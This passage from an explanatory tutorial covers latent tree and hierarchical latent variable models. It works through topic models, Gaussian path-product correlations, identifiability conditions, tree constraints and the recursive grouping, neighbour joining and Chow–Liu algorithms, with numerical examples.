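# Learning latent tree and hierarchical latent variable models from observed data

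## Hidden trees and hierarchies: the basic ideas

A latent tree model accounts for the dependence among measured quantities by adding unmeasured ones and joining all of them in a tree. Zwiernik (2017), in *Latent tree models*, describes uses in several sciences. Biologists reconstruct the descent of species from the DNA of living ones, and engineers infer the layout of a computer network from packet arrival times. Hierarchical latent models are a wider family in which unmeasured quantities may sit above other unmeasured quantities, with or without the tree restriction. In both cases the data contain only the measured quantities, so the analyst has to work out from their statistical pattern how many unmeasured ones there are and how they connect.

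*Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives an easy example from text. It uses postings from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of messages to internet discussion groups. The data record only whether each of 30 words appears in a posting, not what the posting is about. The words still fall into clumps. *Nasa*, *space*, *shuttle* and *mission* tend to appear together, as do *orbit*, *earth*, *solar* and *satellite*, and *lunar* and *moon*. The algorithm placed one hidden yes-or-no variable above each clump, then a broader one above those three variables because the clumps themselves tend to co-occur.

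The broader variable splits the postings into a group of about 5%, in which *space* has probability 0.58 and *orbit* 0.33, and a remainder in which the same words have probabilities 0.04 and 0.01. This grouping came from the co-occurrences of words. Chen and colleagues suggest the label "NASA" for the small group, based on their reading of the word list. The full model has 14 hidden variables, including one for sport and one for computers, each with narrower topics below it.

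A variable's position above others in the tree implies only that it accounts for dependence among them, not that its group contains theirs. The NASA group contains 5% of the postings, while the supposedly narrower group below it, identified by *orbit*, *earth*, *solar* and *satellite*, contains 6%.

### Variables, independence and trees

An observed variable is one whose values the data record, such as the presence of the word *orbit*. A latent variable belongs to the model, but nobody records its values; "hidden variable" means the same. The link between the two is conditional independence. Variables x and y are conditionally independent given h if, for anyone who already knows h, learning x changes nothing in the probabilities for y:

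p(x, y | h) = p(x | h) · p(y | h)

*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) illustrates the idea with the example of asking people in the street for the time. Their answers agree closely because each person goes by the standard time, not because they influence one another. Given the standard time, the answers are independent.

The newsgroup example shows how strong such an effect can be. In the fitted model, *space* and *orbit* are independent both inside and outside the NASA group, so the probability that a posting contains both is 0.05 × 0.58 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.01, or about 0.010. Over all postings, *space* has probability 0.067 and *orbit* 0.026, so if the words were independent overall, they would appear together with probability 0.0017. The hidden variable makes the pair nearly six times as common as that, with no direct link between the words.

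A graphical model represents many such statements in a single graph. Each variable is a node, edges mark direct dependence, and every variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so exactly one path runs between any two nodes, and the two are independent given any variable between them on that path. The path from *space* to *orbit* passes through the NASA variable, which justifies the calculation above. But the path from *space* to *nasa* passes only through the lower variable that the two words share, so those words remain dependent even within the NASA group.

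Separation gives the joint distribution of a tree a simple form, which Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, write as a product of single-variable terms and edge terms:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ) × ∏₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ p(xᵢ, xⱼ) / ( p(xᵢ) p(xⱼ) )

The left-hand product runs over all variables, observed and latent, and would equal the joint distribution if they were independent. The right-hand product runs over the edges. Each of its terms is above 1 when the two values occur together more often than they would by chance, and below 1 when they do so less often. In the smallest case, where a hidden variable h connects x₁ and x₂, conditional independence gives the joint distribution as p(h) p(x₁ | h) p(x₂ | h). Writing each p(x | h) as p(x) times p(x, h) / (p(x) p(h)) gives the formula above.

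An equivalent form takes any node as the root and directs all edges away from it. The joint distribution is then the root's distribution multiplied by the probability of every other variable given its parent, the node just above it. The choice of root does not change the distribution, so no one can tell from the data which hidden variable belongs at the top. Chen and colleagues point their edges downwards to aid interpretation, because their algorithm builds the model layer by layer.

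The data only give information about the distribution of the observed variables, which is the joint distribution summed over all values of the hidden variables. A tree with hidden variables can describe this distribution with far fewer parameters than an unrestricted model. Thirty words, each recorded as yes or no, have more than a billion possible combinations, and an unrestricted distribution needs a probability for nearly every one. A tree over the 30 words and 14 hidden variables needs 87 parameters, one for the root and two for each of the 43 edges.

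### Three classes of model

The simplest latent structure is a star, in which one hidden variable is connected to every observed variable. For categorical data this is the latent class model, and for Gaussian data it is factor analysis with a single factor. Both models assume that the observed variables are independent given the hidden variable. Zhang (2004), in *Hierarchical Latent Class Models for Cluster Analysis*, points out that this assumption is often untrue of real data, a problem known as local dependence. In the newsgroup data, for example, a single yes-or-no variable cannot account for the groups of words about space, hockey and graphics cards all at once.

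One remedy is to give the hidden variable more states, but with too many states the model can fit any distribution and so reveals no structure. Choi and colleagues note that a single hidden variable with 2ᵐ states can reproduce any distribution over m yes-or-no variables.

A latent tree uses several simple hidden variables. Different groups of observed variables are connected to different hidden variables, and the groups depend on each other through the edges between those hidden variables. Many familiar models are special cases, including evolutionary trees and the hidden Markov model, in which a chain of hidden states produces one observation at each step. Most work puts the observed variables at the tips of the tree, though Choi and colleagues also allow them in the interior.

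The widest class lets a variable have several parents, which is useful for modeling language. Choi and colleagues note that *program* occurs in both "space program" and "computer program". As a leaf in a tree, the word can have only one topic as its parent, but in a general hierarchy it can have both. Two variables may then have several paths between them, so one variable is no longer enough to separate them. Parents can also become dependent once a child they share is observed. In Pearl's example, a detector goes off if any of several tossed coins lands heads. With two fair coins, the tosses are independent. Once the detector has gone off, the first coin has probability 2/3 of being heads, and learning that the second is tails raises this to 1.

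The number of parameters also grows quickly, since a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs, in principle, a table of 2ᵏ probabilities. In a deep belief network, an early kind of deep learning model, each unit connects to every unit in the adjacent layers. *Latent Tree Analysis* (2016) treats deep belief networks and trees as two extremes and proposes exploring the sparse networks between them.

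The idea of a hidden common source is much older than these graphs. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Spearman reported correlations among pupils' school subjects, musical talent and ability to tell tones apart, ranging from 0.83 for Classics with French to 0.40 for music with tone discrimination. He attributed them to one common function, and factor analysis developed from that argument. Paul Lazarsfeld introduced the latent class model for categorical answers in 1950; as Agresti (2013) recounts, it drew more attention after a 1968 textbook by Lazarsfeld and Henry. Phylogenetics, the study of evolutionary descent, developed its own methods for trees with living species at the tips and unobserved ancestors inside. Pearl brought hidden trees into artificial intelligence in the 1986 paper, then covered learning hidden causes in a section of his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning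 in Intelligent Systems*. He borrowed the algebra for three variables from Lazarsfeld. In a 2004 paper, Zhang searched for whole trees of latent class variables, which researchers began to call latent tree models in 2008. Choi and colleagues, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2011, gave algorithms that build the tree from pairwise statistics and are guaranteed to recover it from enough data.

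Researchers who study "natural abstractions" are interested in hierarchical latent variable models because they conjecture that many different minds would settle on the same high-level summaries of the world. Some also conjecture that these summaries nest inside one another, much as topics do. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state conditions under which one agent's latent variable must be a function of any latent variable that another agent could use for the same observations. Hidden variables recovered from data can be tested against those conditions.

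### Three tasks and a four-variable example

Choi and colleagues split the learning problem into three tasks: finding the number of latent variables, finding how they connect to one another and to the observed variables, and estimating the parameters. In the newsgroup model, the results are 14 latent variables, an arrangement of topics above words, and probabilities such as 0.58 and 0.04. The tasks depend on one another, since we can't estimate a parameter for an edge before deciding that the edge exists.

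Zwiernik lists a separate task for after the model is learned, which is to infer the hidden values for a new case, such as whether a particular posting belongs to the NASA group. A standard algorithm does this efficiently on a tree, but finding the tree is much harder.

Four observed variables are enough to show how the structure leaves its mark on the data. Let variables 1 and 2 hang from a hidden variable h1, let 3 and 4 hang from h2, and let an edge join h1 to h2. One might picture 1 and 2 as marks in French and English, 3 and 4 as marks in algebra and geometry, and h1 and h2 as verbal and mathematical ability. The correlations along the edges are:

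- 0.8 between 1 and h1
- 0.7 between 2 and h1
- 0.9 between 3 and h2
- 0.6 between 4 and h2
- 0.5 between h1 and h2

Suppose all six variables are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The tree can then be written as linear equations with independent noise: x₁ = 0.8 h1 + noise, h2 = 0.5 h1 + noise, x₃ = 0.9 h2 + noise, and so on. Substituting the equation for h2 into the one for x₃ gives x₃ = 0.45 h1 + noise. The correlation between 1 and 3 is the average of x₁x₃. The noise terms average out and leave 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, which is the product of the three edge correlations on the path from 1 to 3. Zwiernik states the general rule that the correlation between any two variables in a Gaussian tree is the product of the correlations along the path between them. It also holds when every variable has two values.

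| Pair | Path | Product | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1–h1–2 | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 4 | 3–h2–4 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–h1–h2–3 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 4 | 1–h1–h2–4 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 2 and 3 | 2–h1–h2–3 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.315 |
| 2 and 4 | 2–h1–h2–4 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.21 |

A learning method is given only an estimate of the right-hand column, computed from a finite sample. Grouping the most strongly correlated variables would recover the true pairs in this example, but it can give the wrong pairs in other trees. If the edge between h1 and h2 had correlation 0.9 instead of 0.5, variables 1 and 3 would correlate at 0.648, more than 1 and 2 at 0.56, although 1 and 2 would still be attached to the same hidden variable.

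The table rules out a star. If one hidden variable h stood above all four variables, with correlations a, b and c to variables 1, 2 and 3, then by the path rule the correlations among those three would be ab, ac and bc. So a² would equal the correlation of 1 with 2, times that of 1 with 3, divided by that of 2 with 3, which is 0.56 × 0.36 / 0.315 = 0.64, giving a = 0.8. But the same calculation on variables 1, 3 and 4 gives a² = 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.54 = 0.16, so a would also have to be 0.4, which is impossible for a single hidden variable.

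Pearl's observation about triplets explains the clash. The paths between any three tips of a tree meet at exactly one interior node. For variables 1, 2 and 3, that node is h1, whose correlation with variable 1 is 0.8. For variables 1, 3 and 4, it is h2, whose correlation with variable 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

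## What the observed data can determine about a hidden tree

Unlimited data would give the exact distribution of the observed variables. Several trees may produce that distribution, in which case more data on the same variables cannot show which tree is correct. A feature of the tree is identifiable if every tree that produces the distribution shares it, ignoring the names of the hidden variables. In the four-variable example, with some restrictions on the trees we consider, we can identify the number of hidden variables, the pairing of 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the five edge correlations up to sign.

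### Hidden variables that leave no trace

Without restrictions, anyone could add hidden variables at will. In his 1988 book Pearl gave two conditions that prevent this, which Choi and colleagues adopt:

- Each hidden variable has at least three neighbours.
- Neighbouring variables are neither independent nor perfectly dependent.

A tree that meets both is a minimal latent tree.

The first condition is needed because hidden variables can be added to an edge without changing any observed correlation. For example, the edge between h1 and h2 has correlation 0.5. If a new hidden variable k is inserted between them, with correlation 0.8 to h1 and 0.625 to h2, the product is still 0.5. Correlations of 0.7 and 0.714 would also work, as would a chain of ten such variables. The same holds for yes-or-no variables. *Tree cumulants and the geometry of binary tree models* (Zwiernik and Smith, 2010) notes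 that removing a node with two neighbours leaves the set of possible observed distributions unchanged. A hidden variable with only one neighbour can also be removed, simply because its probabilities sum to 1.

The second condition is that no edge has correlation 0 or 1. If h1 and h2 had correlation 1, they would be the same variable, and the tree would be a star. The tree that pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 would collapse to the same star, so both pairings would fit the data equally well. If h1 and h2 had correlation 0, variables 1 and 2 would be independent of 3 and 4, and h1 would in effect have only two neighbours. The data would determine the product 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 but neither factor. In a larger tree, one could also cut the zero edge and reattach the detached part anywhere by another zero edge without changing the distribution.

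A third restriction limits the number of states of a hidden variable, because a hidden variable with 2ᵐ states can fit any distribution of m yes-or-no variables. Each possible row of data gets its own state, which has that row's probability and fixes all m values. The observed variables are then independent given the hidden one, because each is constant once the state is known. Zwiernik gives a bound showing that half as many states are enough, with one state for each combination of the first m − 1 values and the last value random given the state. The correlations in the four-variable example rule out a star with a yes-or-no centre, but a star whose centre has eight states would fit them perfectly.

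To avoid redundancy, a hidden variable must have fewer states than the product of its neighbours' numbers of states divided by the largest of those numbers (Zwiernik's bound). No one has found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so most of the theory assumes that all variables, hidden and observed, have the same number of states, or that each is a single Gaussian quantity.

### The shape follows from pairs

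Within these limits, the distributions of pairs of observed variables determine the shape of the minimal tree. Four variables are enough to show why. They can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, the table gives the product of the two correlations within the pairs, both for the original example and for the variant in which the edge between h1 and h2 has correlation 0.9.

| Split | Inner edge 0.5 | Inner edge 0.9 |
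|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.56 × 0.54 = 0.302 | 0.56 × 0.54 = 0.302 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.36 × 0.21 = 0.076 | 0.648 × 0.378 = 0.245 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.24 × 0.315 = 0.076 | 0.432 × 0.567 = 0.245 |

The paths from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4 both cross the inner edge, as do those from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. The last two products therefore contain the square of the inner edge's correlation, and the first does not. The largest product identifies the true split, even in the variant, where grouping the most strongly correlated variables gives the wrong one. The ratio of the smaller product to the larger is 0.25 in one case and 0.81 in the other, and its square root is the inner edge's correlation, 0.5 or 0.9. If all three products are equal, the tree is a star.

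For more variables, it helps to take logarithms. The information distance between two variables is the negative logarithm of their absolute correlation. Correlations multiply along a path, so these distances add. Devroye, Lugosi and Zwiernik (2024), in *Learning latent tree models with small query complexity*, state the theorem behind most of the field, which Buneman published in 1974. A table of distances comes from a tree if and only if it satisfies the four-point condition, which requires that for every four variables, the two largest of the three sums of distances (one for each split into two pairs) are equal. The tree and its edge lengths are then unique, provided every length is above zero, which rules out perfect dependence. If each hidden variable has exactly three neighbours and the m observed variables are the tips, the splits of m − 3 well-chosen sets of four determine the tree.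 For 30 words, that is 27 of the 27,405 sets of four.

Devroye and colleagues point out that the argument needs only one property of the distribution: the expected value of each variable must be a linear function of its neighbour. Gaussian and yes-or-no variables have this property automatically. For variables with more states, the distance uses determinants:

d = −log( |det J| / √(det Mᵢ · det Mⱼ) )

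Here J is the table of joint probabilities for variables i and j, and each M is a diagonal matrix of one variable's own probabilities. With two states, the distance reduces to the correlation formula. With three or more, a child can depend on its parent even when the determinant is zero and the distance infinite. In Zwiernik's example, the parent's first two states give the child the same probabilities and the third gives different ones. The second minimality condition is therefore too weak here, and the theorem needs every edge to have a nonzero determinant.

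### What stays open: the root and the labels

The observed data cannot determine the root of the tree, and therefore cannot determine the direction of any edge. This is a problem in biology, where the root gives the order of evolutionary events. Kaehler (2016), in *Full Reconstruction of Non-Stationary Strand-Symmetric Models on Rooted Phylogenies*, writes that none of the popular models of DNA change can locate the root without outside information. Biologists often supply this information by adding an outgroup, a species they already know branched off first.

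The signs or labels of the hidden variables are also arbitrary. Replacing h1 by −h1 changes its three edge correlations to −0.8, −0.7 and −0.5, but every path through h1 uses two of those edges, so the minus signs cancel and the observed correlations stay the same. If h1 stood for verbal ability, −h1 stands for the lack of it. Each yes-or-no hidden variable doubles the number of equivalent descriptions, so the newsgroup model, which has 14 hidden variables, has 16,384. A convention can pick one of them. The lecture notes *Identifiability of Markov Models* mention one that suits evolutionary trees, where parent and child have the same set of states. It requires the largest entry in each column of the table of child given parent to be the one where the two states agree.

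### Edge strengths from triples

The calculation that ruled out the star in the example is a general formula for edge strengths. For three observed variables whose paths meet at h1,

ρ(1, h1)² = ρ₁₂ · ρ₁₃ / ρ₂₃

which came to 0.64 in the example, a correlation of 0.8 up to sign. The formula works because the numerator contains the edge from 1 to h1 twice, while everything else in it cancels against the denominator. Using variable 4 in place of 3 gives 0.56 × 0.24 / 0.21, which is again 0.64. The remaining edges follow by division: 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 for variable 2, and so on round the tree. The formula fails when the correlation in the denominator is zero.

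In a Gaussian tree this settles everything, since the model has no parameters beyond the edge correlations and each variable's mean and variance. Yes-or-no variables need more. Zwiernik and Smith consider a hidden variable h with three observed children, a model with seven parameters: the probability that h = 1, and the probability of each child given each value of h. The pairs supply only six numbers, three means and three covariances. The seventh comes from the triple, as the average product of the three variables' deviations from their means, μ₁₂₃. Writing p for the probability that h = 1 and μ₁₂ and so on for the covariances,

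(1 − 2p)² = μ₁₂₃² / (μ₁₂₃² + 4 μ₁₂ μ₁₃ μ₂₃)

If μ₁₂₃ is zero, the two hidden groups are equal in size; a large positive or negative value means that one group is small. The same count applies to bigger trees. In the newsgroup model, pairs of words determine 30 word frequencies and 43 edge correlations, or 73 of the 87 parameters. The other 14 are the sizes of the hidden groups, including the 5% share of the NASA group. An algorithm has to use three words at a time to learn those sizes.

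With more than two states, pairs are not enough for another reason. The joint table of two observed variables is a product of matrices, one for each variable's dependence on the hidden one, and a matrix can generally be factored in many ways. A third variable provides several such tables, one for each of its values, all built from the same factors with different weights. Chang (1996), in *Full Reconstruction of Markov-Models on Evolutionary Trees*, used this to prove that triples determine the parameters of almost every such tree, up to the labels of the hidden states. Choi and colleagues credit Chang and Hartigan (1991) with showing that pairs are not enough in general. Tensor decomposition, covered in a later section, provides an algorithm that uses triples.

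### Data that no tree can produce

A squared correlation must lie between 0 and 1, but the triple formula can give values outside that range. Suppose variable 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with both 2 and 3, which have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The formula gives 0.36 / 0.3 = 1.2. If all three correlations have size 0.3 and one is negative, it gives −0.3. Gaussian variables can have either set of correlations, but neither set can come from a tree.

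Shiers, Zwiernik and colleagues (2015), in *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models and model selection*, worked out the full list of such conditions. A correlation matrix without zeros belongs to a Gaussian tree of a given shape exactly when it satisfies all of the following:

- For any three observed variables, the product of their three correlations is positive.
- For any three, the product of two correlations is no larger in size than the third.
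- For any four that the tree splits into 1, 2 and 3, 4, ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃, and this product is no larger in size than ρ₁₂ρ₃₄.

Only about 20% of all possible correlation matrices for three variables, by volume, satisfy the first two conditions. With four or more variables, the equalities also apply, and their number grows quickly. Thirty observed variables have 435 correlations, but a tree in which every hidden variable has three neighbours has only 57 edges, so the correlations must satisfy 378 independent equalities. *Algebraic geometry of Gaussian Bayesian networks* (2007) proves that the equalities alone can distinguish one tree from another. But they can't replace the inequalities, because with three variables there are no equalities.

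For yes-or-no variables the constraints are even tighter. *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model* (Zwiernik and Smith, 2009) reports that a single yes-or-no hidden variable can account for only 8% of the possible distributions over three observed ones. The paper also shows that checking the pairs is not enough. In one of its examples, three events each have probability 0.15 and every pair has correlation 0.49. The triple formula gives 0.49, so each edge would have a correlation of 0.7, which is a valid value. But the events tend to happen all together or singly. All three occur in 8.4% of cases, and any given pair occurs without the third in only 0.09%. Solving for the remaining parameters puts 7% of cases in the smaller hidden group and gives each event a probability of 1.06 within it, which is impossible.

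This impossible value results from the cases outside that group, where each event would have a probability of about 0.08. If the events were independent there, a given pair would occur without the third event in nearly 0.6% of all cases, far more than the 0.09% in the data. To match the data, a probability inside the small group would have to be negative.

Real data have sampling error, so a violation may be due to chance. To account for this, Shiers and colleagues draw many correlation matrices that are plausible given the sample and calculate the share that satisfy the inequalities. They use a significance test for the exact equalities, because a randomly drawn matrix almost never satisfies one.

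The study applied both tests to growth curves of five yeast species in 96 environments. Other researchers had proposed a tree for these species, but one species may be a hybrid, which would have two parents and so not fit a tree. For the four main patterns of variation in the curves, 31%, 2%, 18% and 3% of the plausible matrices drawn satisfied the inequalities for three variables. The first and third patterns then passed the equality test for the proposed tree, with p-values of 0.72 and 0.96. The study concludes that a tree suits those two patterns and that the other two give some reason to consider broader models. Support for the tree is weak even for the first and third patterns, since most of their plausible matrices violated the inequalities.

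A second application used recordings of spoken numbers in French, Italian, Portuguese and two forms of Spanish. Four of 15 components of pronunciation satisfied the inequalities in at least 74% of draws. Shiers and colleagues tested all 15 possible trees on each of these four. Several trees passed for each component, and each component had a different best-fitting tree. Here the tests could establish that some tree was plausible, but they did little to identify which one.

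### Trees fitted to data from something else

Most methods return a tree whether or not one fits the data. If the three products for four variables are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the largest-product rule chooses the first split, although in a true tree the other two products would be equal. With more variables, the splits chosen for different sets of four may not all fit in a single tree. Choi and colleagues note that finding the tree that agrees with as many of these splits as possible is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

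Maximum likelihood fitting has its own problems. Zwiernik and Smith constructed a table of 10,000 cases on three yes-or-no variables in which the first and second are negatively correlated but both correlate positively with the third. The triple formula gives about −0.15 for the first variable, so no tree fits. They ran EM, a standard algorithm that improves the parameters step by step, from random starting points. It reached two different solutions, apart from relabelling. In the better one, the hidden variable is the second observed variable with yes and no swapped. A larger sample would not help, because the distribution itself does not fit a tree. Zwiernik and Smith expect real data to satisfy all the constraints only very rarely, so such solutions should be common.

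Zwiernik considers the tree assumption reasonable for evolutionary descent but not for survey data from medicine and the social sciences. Even in biology, hybrids and genes that pass between species require networks with loops. In *Distinguishing level-1 phylogenetic networks on the basis of data*, Gross, van Iersel and colleagues (2021) proved that some of these networks are also identifiable. For surveys, Zwiernik reports that methods that compare models by a score tend to do better than methods designed to find the "true" tree.

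The learned tree is then an approximation, and which tree is learned depends on the measure of fit. The edge strengths describe the approximation, and the hidden variables need not correspond to anything that produced the data. For those who want only the tree's shape, Zwiernik and Smith suggest keeping the constraints on covariances and dropping the rest. Such a tree still shows which variables are more closely related, but the observed variables no longer have to be independent given the hidden ones.

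## Building a tree from pairwise distances: recursive grouping and Chow–Liu grouping

The pairwise distributions determine the shape of a minimal latent tree, but an algorithm still has to find it. Sébastien Roch proved in 2006 that finding the tree with the highest likelihood is NP-hard. Pearl's 1988 book gives a faster method, which uses just enough sets of four variables to locate each observed variable in the tree. It is correct when the correlations are exact but does poorly when they are estimated from samples. Choi and colleagues developed recursive grouping and Chow–Liu grouping, which compare variables three at a time. Both return the correct tree from exact distances and have versions for distances estimated from data.

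### Distances that add along a path

The information distance between Gaussian variables, d(i,j) = −log |ρᵢⱼ| with natural logarithms, adds along a path because correlations multiply. The proof takes only a few lines. Take three Gaussian variables a, b and c, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where b lies on the path from a to c. Given b, the expected value of a is ρ(a,b)·b and that of c is ρ(b,c)·b. Since a and c are independent given b, the expected value of their product given b is the product of these two. Averaging over b gives

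ρ(a,c) = ρ(a,b) · ρ(b,c) · E[b²] = ρ(a,b) · ρ(b,c)

because b has variance 1. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives d(a,c) = d(a,b) + d(b,c). On a longer path, the same step at each variable in turn shows that the distance between the ends is the sum of the edge lengths.

The determinant distance for discrete variables adds for a similar reason. In terms of its joint tables J and diagonal matrices M, conditional independence gives

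J(a,c) = J(a,b) · M(b)⁻¹ · J(b,c)

The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so det J(a,c) equals det J(a,b) times det J(b,c), divided by det M(b). Dividing both sides by √(det M(a) · det M(c)) turns the right side into a product of normalised determinants, one for each edge, so their logarithms add.

The formula becomes simpler when all K values of a variable are equally likely and a change to any particular other value has the same probability θ:

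d = −(K − 1) log(1 − Kθ)

For example, with the four DNA bases, if θ is 0.05 along one edge, a base stays the same with probability 0.85 and the edge has length 0.669. Two such edges have a total length of 1.339, which corresponds to θ = 0.09 and a probability of 0.73 that the bases at the two ends agree. That probability is slightly more than 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 because the second change sometimes reverses the first. The distance accounts for these reversals, so it adds up along the path, whereas a simple count of differing bases would not.

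### The sibling test

Two tips of a tree are siblings if they hang from the same hidden variable. To find siblings, Choi and colleagues take two observed variables i and j and calculate, for every other observed variable k,

Φ = d(i,k) − d(j,k)

The path from k joins the path between i and j at some node w. The stretch from w to k is part of both distances and cancels, which leaves Φ = d(i,w) − d(j,w). The value of Φ therefore gives the position on the path between i and j where the branch to k leaves. It is −d(i,j) if the branch leaves at i, +d(i,j) if it leaves at j, and something in between if it leaves at an interior node. There are three possible results:

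- If Φ is the same for every k and lies strictly between −d(i,j) and d(i,j), all branches leave at one interior node, so i and j are sibling tips.
- If Φ equals d(i,j) for every k, all branches leave at j, so i is a tip attached directly to j. If it equals −d(i,j) for every k, j is a tip attached to i.
- If Φ varies with k, then i and j are neither sibling tips nor a tip and its parent.

The test depends on the two conditions for a minimal tree. Every hidden variable on the path between i and j has a third neighbour, and the branch through that neighbour leads to an observed variable, which gives a value of Φ for that position on the path. Because no edge has length zero, different positions give different values.

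The table shows the distances and the values of Φ for the four-variable example, where 1 and 2 are connected to h1, 3 and 4 are connected to h2, and the edge between h1 and h2 has correlation 0.5.

| Pair | Distance | Φ for the two other variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5798 | −0.1335 and −0.1335 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6162 | −0.4055 and −0.4055 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0217 | −0.5754 and 0.8109 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.4271 | −0.9808 and 0.4055 |
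| 2 and 3 | 1.1552 | −0.4418 and 0.9445 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.5606 | −0.8473 and 0.5390 |

For variables 1 and 2, the difference is 1.0217 − 1.1552 = −0.1335 when k is 3, and 1.4271 − 1.5606 = −0.1335 when k is 4. Only the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) pass the test. In every other row, the two values differ by 1.386. This is twice the length of the edge between h1 and h2, because moving the junction from one end of that edge to the other lengthens one side of the path by the edge's length and shortens the other by the same amount.

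In the variant with an inner-edge correlation of 0.9, variable 1 is closer to 3 than to 2, but the test still finds the true siblings. The two values of Φ for 1 and 3 differ by only 0.211, so a smaller error in the distances could hide the difference.

### Recursive grouping

Recursive grouping applies the sibling test from the tips inwards. It keeps a set of active variables, which at the start are all the observed ones, and repeats the following steps:

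1. Compute Φ for every three active variables.
2. Collect the active variables into families, each made up of sibling tips, a tip and its parent, or both.
3. If a family has no parent among the active variables, add a hidden variable and connect it to every member.
4. Remove the children from the active set and keep the parents, including the new hidden ones.
5. Calculate the distances from each new hidden variable to the other active variables.

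The algorithm stops when one or two active variables remain. If there are two, it joins them with an edge.

The fifth step allows the algorithm to treat a hidden variable as if it were observed. Suppose i and j are children of a new hidden variable h, and k is any other active variable. The two distances d(i,h) and d(j,h) have the sum d(i,j) and the difference Φ, so

d(i,h) = ½ · (d(i,j) + Φ)

This is the triple formula for edge strengths in logarithmic form. For a variable l that was already active, the distance to h is d(h,l) = d(i,l) − d(i,h). If l is a new hidden variable with a child k, then d(h,l) = d(i,k) − d(i,h) − d(k,l).

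In the four-variable example, the first round finds two families. It adds h1 above 1 and 2, and h2 above 3 and 4. The distances are:

- d(1,h1) = ½ (0.5798 − 0.1335) = 0.2231, which is a correlation of 0.8
- d(2,h1) = 0.5798 − 0.2231 = 0.3567, a correlation of 0.7
- d(3,h2) = ½ (0.6162 − 0.4055) = 0.1054, a correlation of 0.9
- d(4,h2) = 0.6162 − 0.1054 = 0.5108, a correlation of 0.6
- d(h1,h2) = 1.0217 − 0.2231 − 0.1054 = 0.6931, a correlation of 0.5

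Only h1 and h2 are still active, so the algorithm joins them and stops. It has recovered the whole tree and all five edge strengths, but not their signs, because the distances don't depend on them.

Larger trees need more rounds. In an example from Choi and colleagues with six observed variables, variable 4 is a tip attached to variable 2, so variable 2 sits inside the tree. In the first round, the algorithm removes 4, keeps its parent 2, and adds a hidden variable above the siblings 5 and 6. With 4 gone, variable 2 counts as a tip. In the second round, the algorithm finds that 2 is a sibling of 1, and that 3 is a sibling of the hidden variable above 5 and 6. It adds a hidden variable above each pair and completes the tree with an edge between these two new variables.

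### Neighbour joining

Biologists usually build trees from distances by neighbour joining, which Saitou and Nei published in 1987. Like recursive grouping, it works inwards from the tips and adds a hidden variable for each group it finds. But it joins only one pair at a time, choosing the pair with the lowest value of

Q(i,j) = (m − 2) · d(i,j) − Σₖ d(i,k) − Σₖ d(j,k)

where m is the number of variables still to be joined. The two sums correct for variables that are far from everything else. Without them, the method would join the closest pair, which is wrong in the variant of the example. With them, Q in the original example is −5.165 for each true pair of siblings and −3.778 for each of the other four pairs. In the variant, Q is −2.813 for 1 and 2 and −2.603 for 1 and 3, so the method again chooses correctly.

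Unlike recursive grouping, neighbour joining places all observed variables at the tips and gives every hidden variable exactly three neighbours. For 80 observed variables, it always creates 78 hidden ones. If the true tree has only two, a later step has to remove the other 76, which Choi and colleagues do by merging variables that are very close together. Q also includes the distances to all other variables, even the longest distances, which are the hardest to estimate, whereas recursive grouping can leave those out.

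### Chow–Liu grouping

Recursive grouping compares every pair of active variables with all the others, although most pairs in a large tree are far apart. Chow–Liu grouping saves time by first working out which observed variables are likely to be close together.

Chow–Liu grouping starts from a method that Chow and Liu published in 1968 for finding the tree without hidden variables that is closest to the observed distribution. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. They showed that this tree has the largest total mutual information along its edges. Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), which rises as the information distance falls. The Chow–Liu tree for Gaussian variables is therefore the minimum spanning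 tree, which connects all the observed variables with the smallest total distance. For discrete variables with several states, the two trees can differ, in which case Choi and colleagues use the minimum spanning tree.

A simple way to build the minimum spanning tree is to go through the pairs from shortest distance to longest and add an edge between each pair unless it would close a loop. In the example, this adds the edges 1–2, 3–4 and 1–3, which form the chain 2–1–3–4.

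Choi and colleagues relate this chain to the latent tree by defining the surrogate of a hidden variable as the observed variable closest to it. The surrogate of h1 is variable 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and the surrogate of h2 is variable 3, with a correlation of 0.9. Merging each hidden variable into its surrogate, called edge contraction, turns the latent tree into the chain.

This holds for every minimal latent tree. Cutting an edge of the latent tree, such as h1–h2, divides the observed variables into two sides, and every path between the sides crosses that edge. If the edge's two ends have different surrogates, the shortest of these paths therefore joins those surrogates, here 1 and 3. A minimum spanning tree always contains the shortest link between the two sides, so it contains the edge 1–3. If both ends have the same surrogate, they merge into that variable.

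Chow–Liu grouping reverses the contraction. It visits each observed variable that has at least two neighbours in the spanning tree, applies recursive grouping to that variable and its current neighbours, and replaces that part of the tree with the result. Neighbour joining can do the same local job. In the example there are two such variables:

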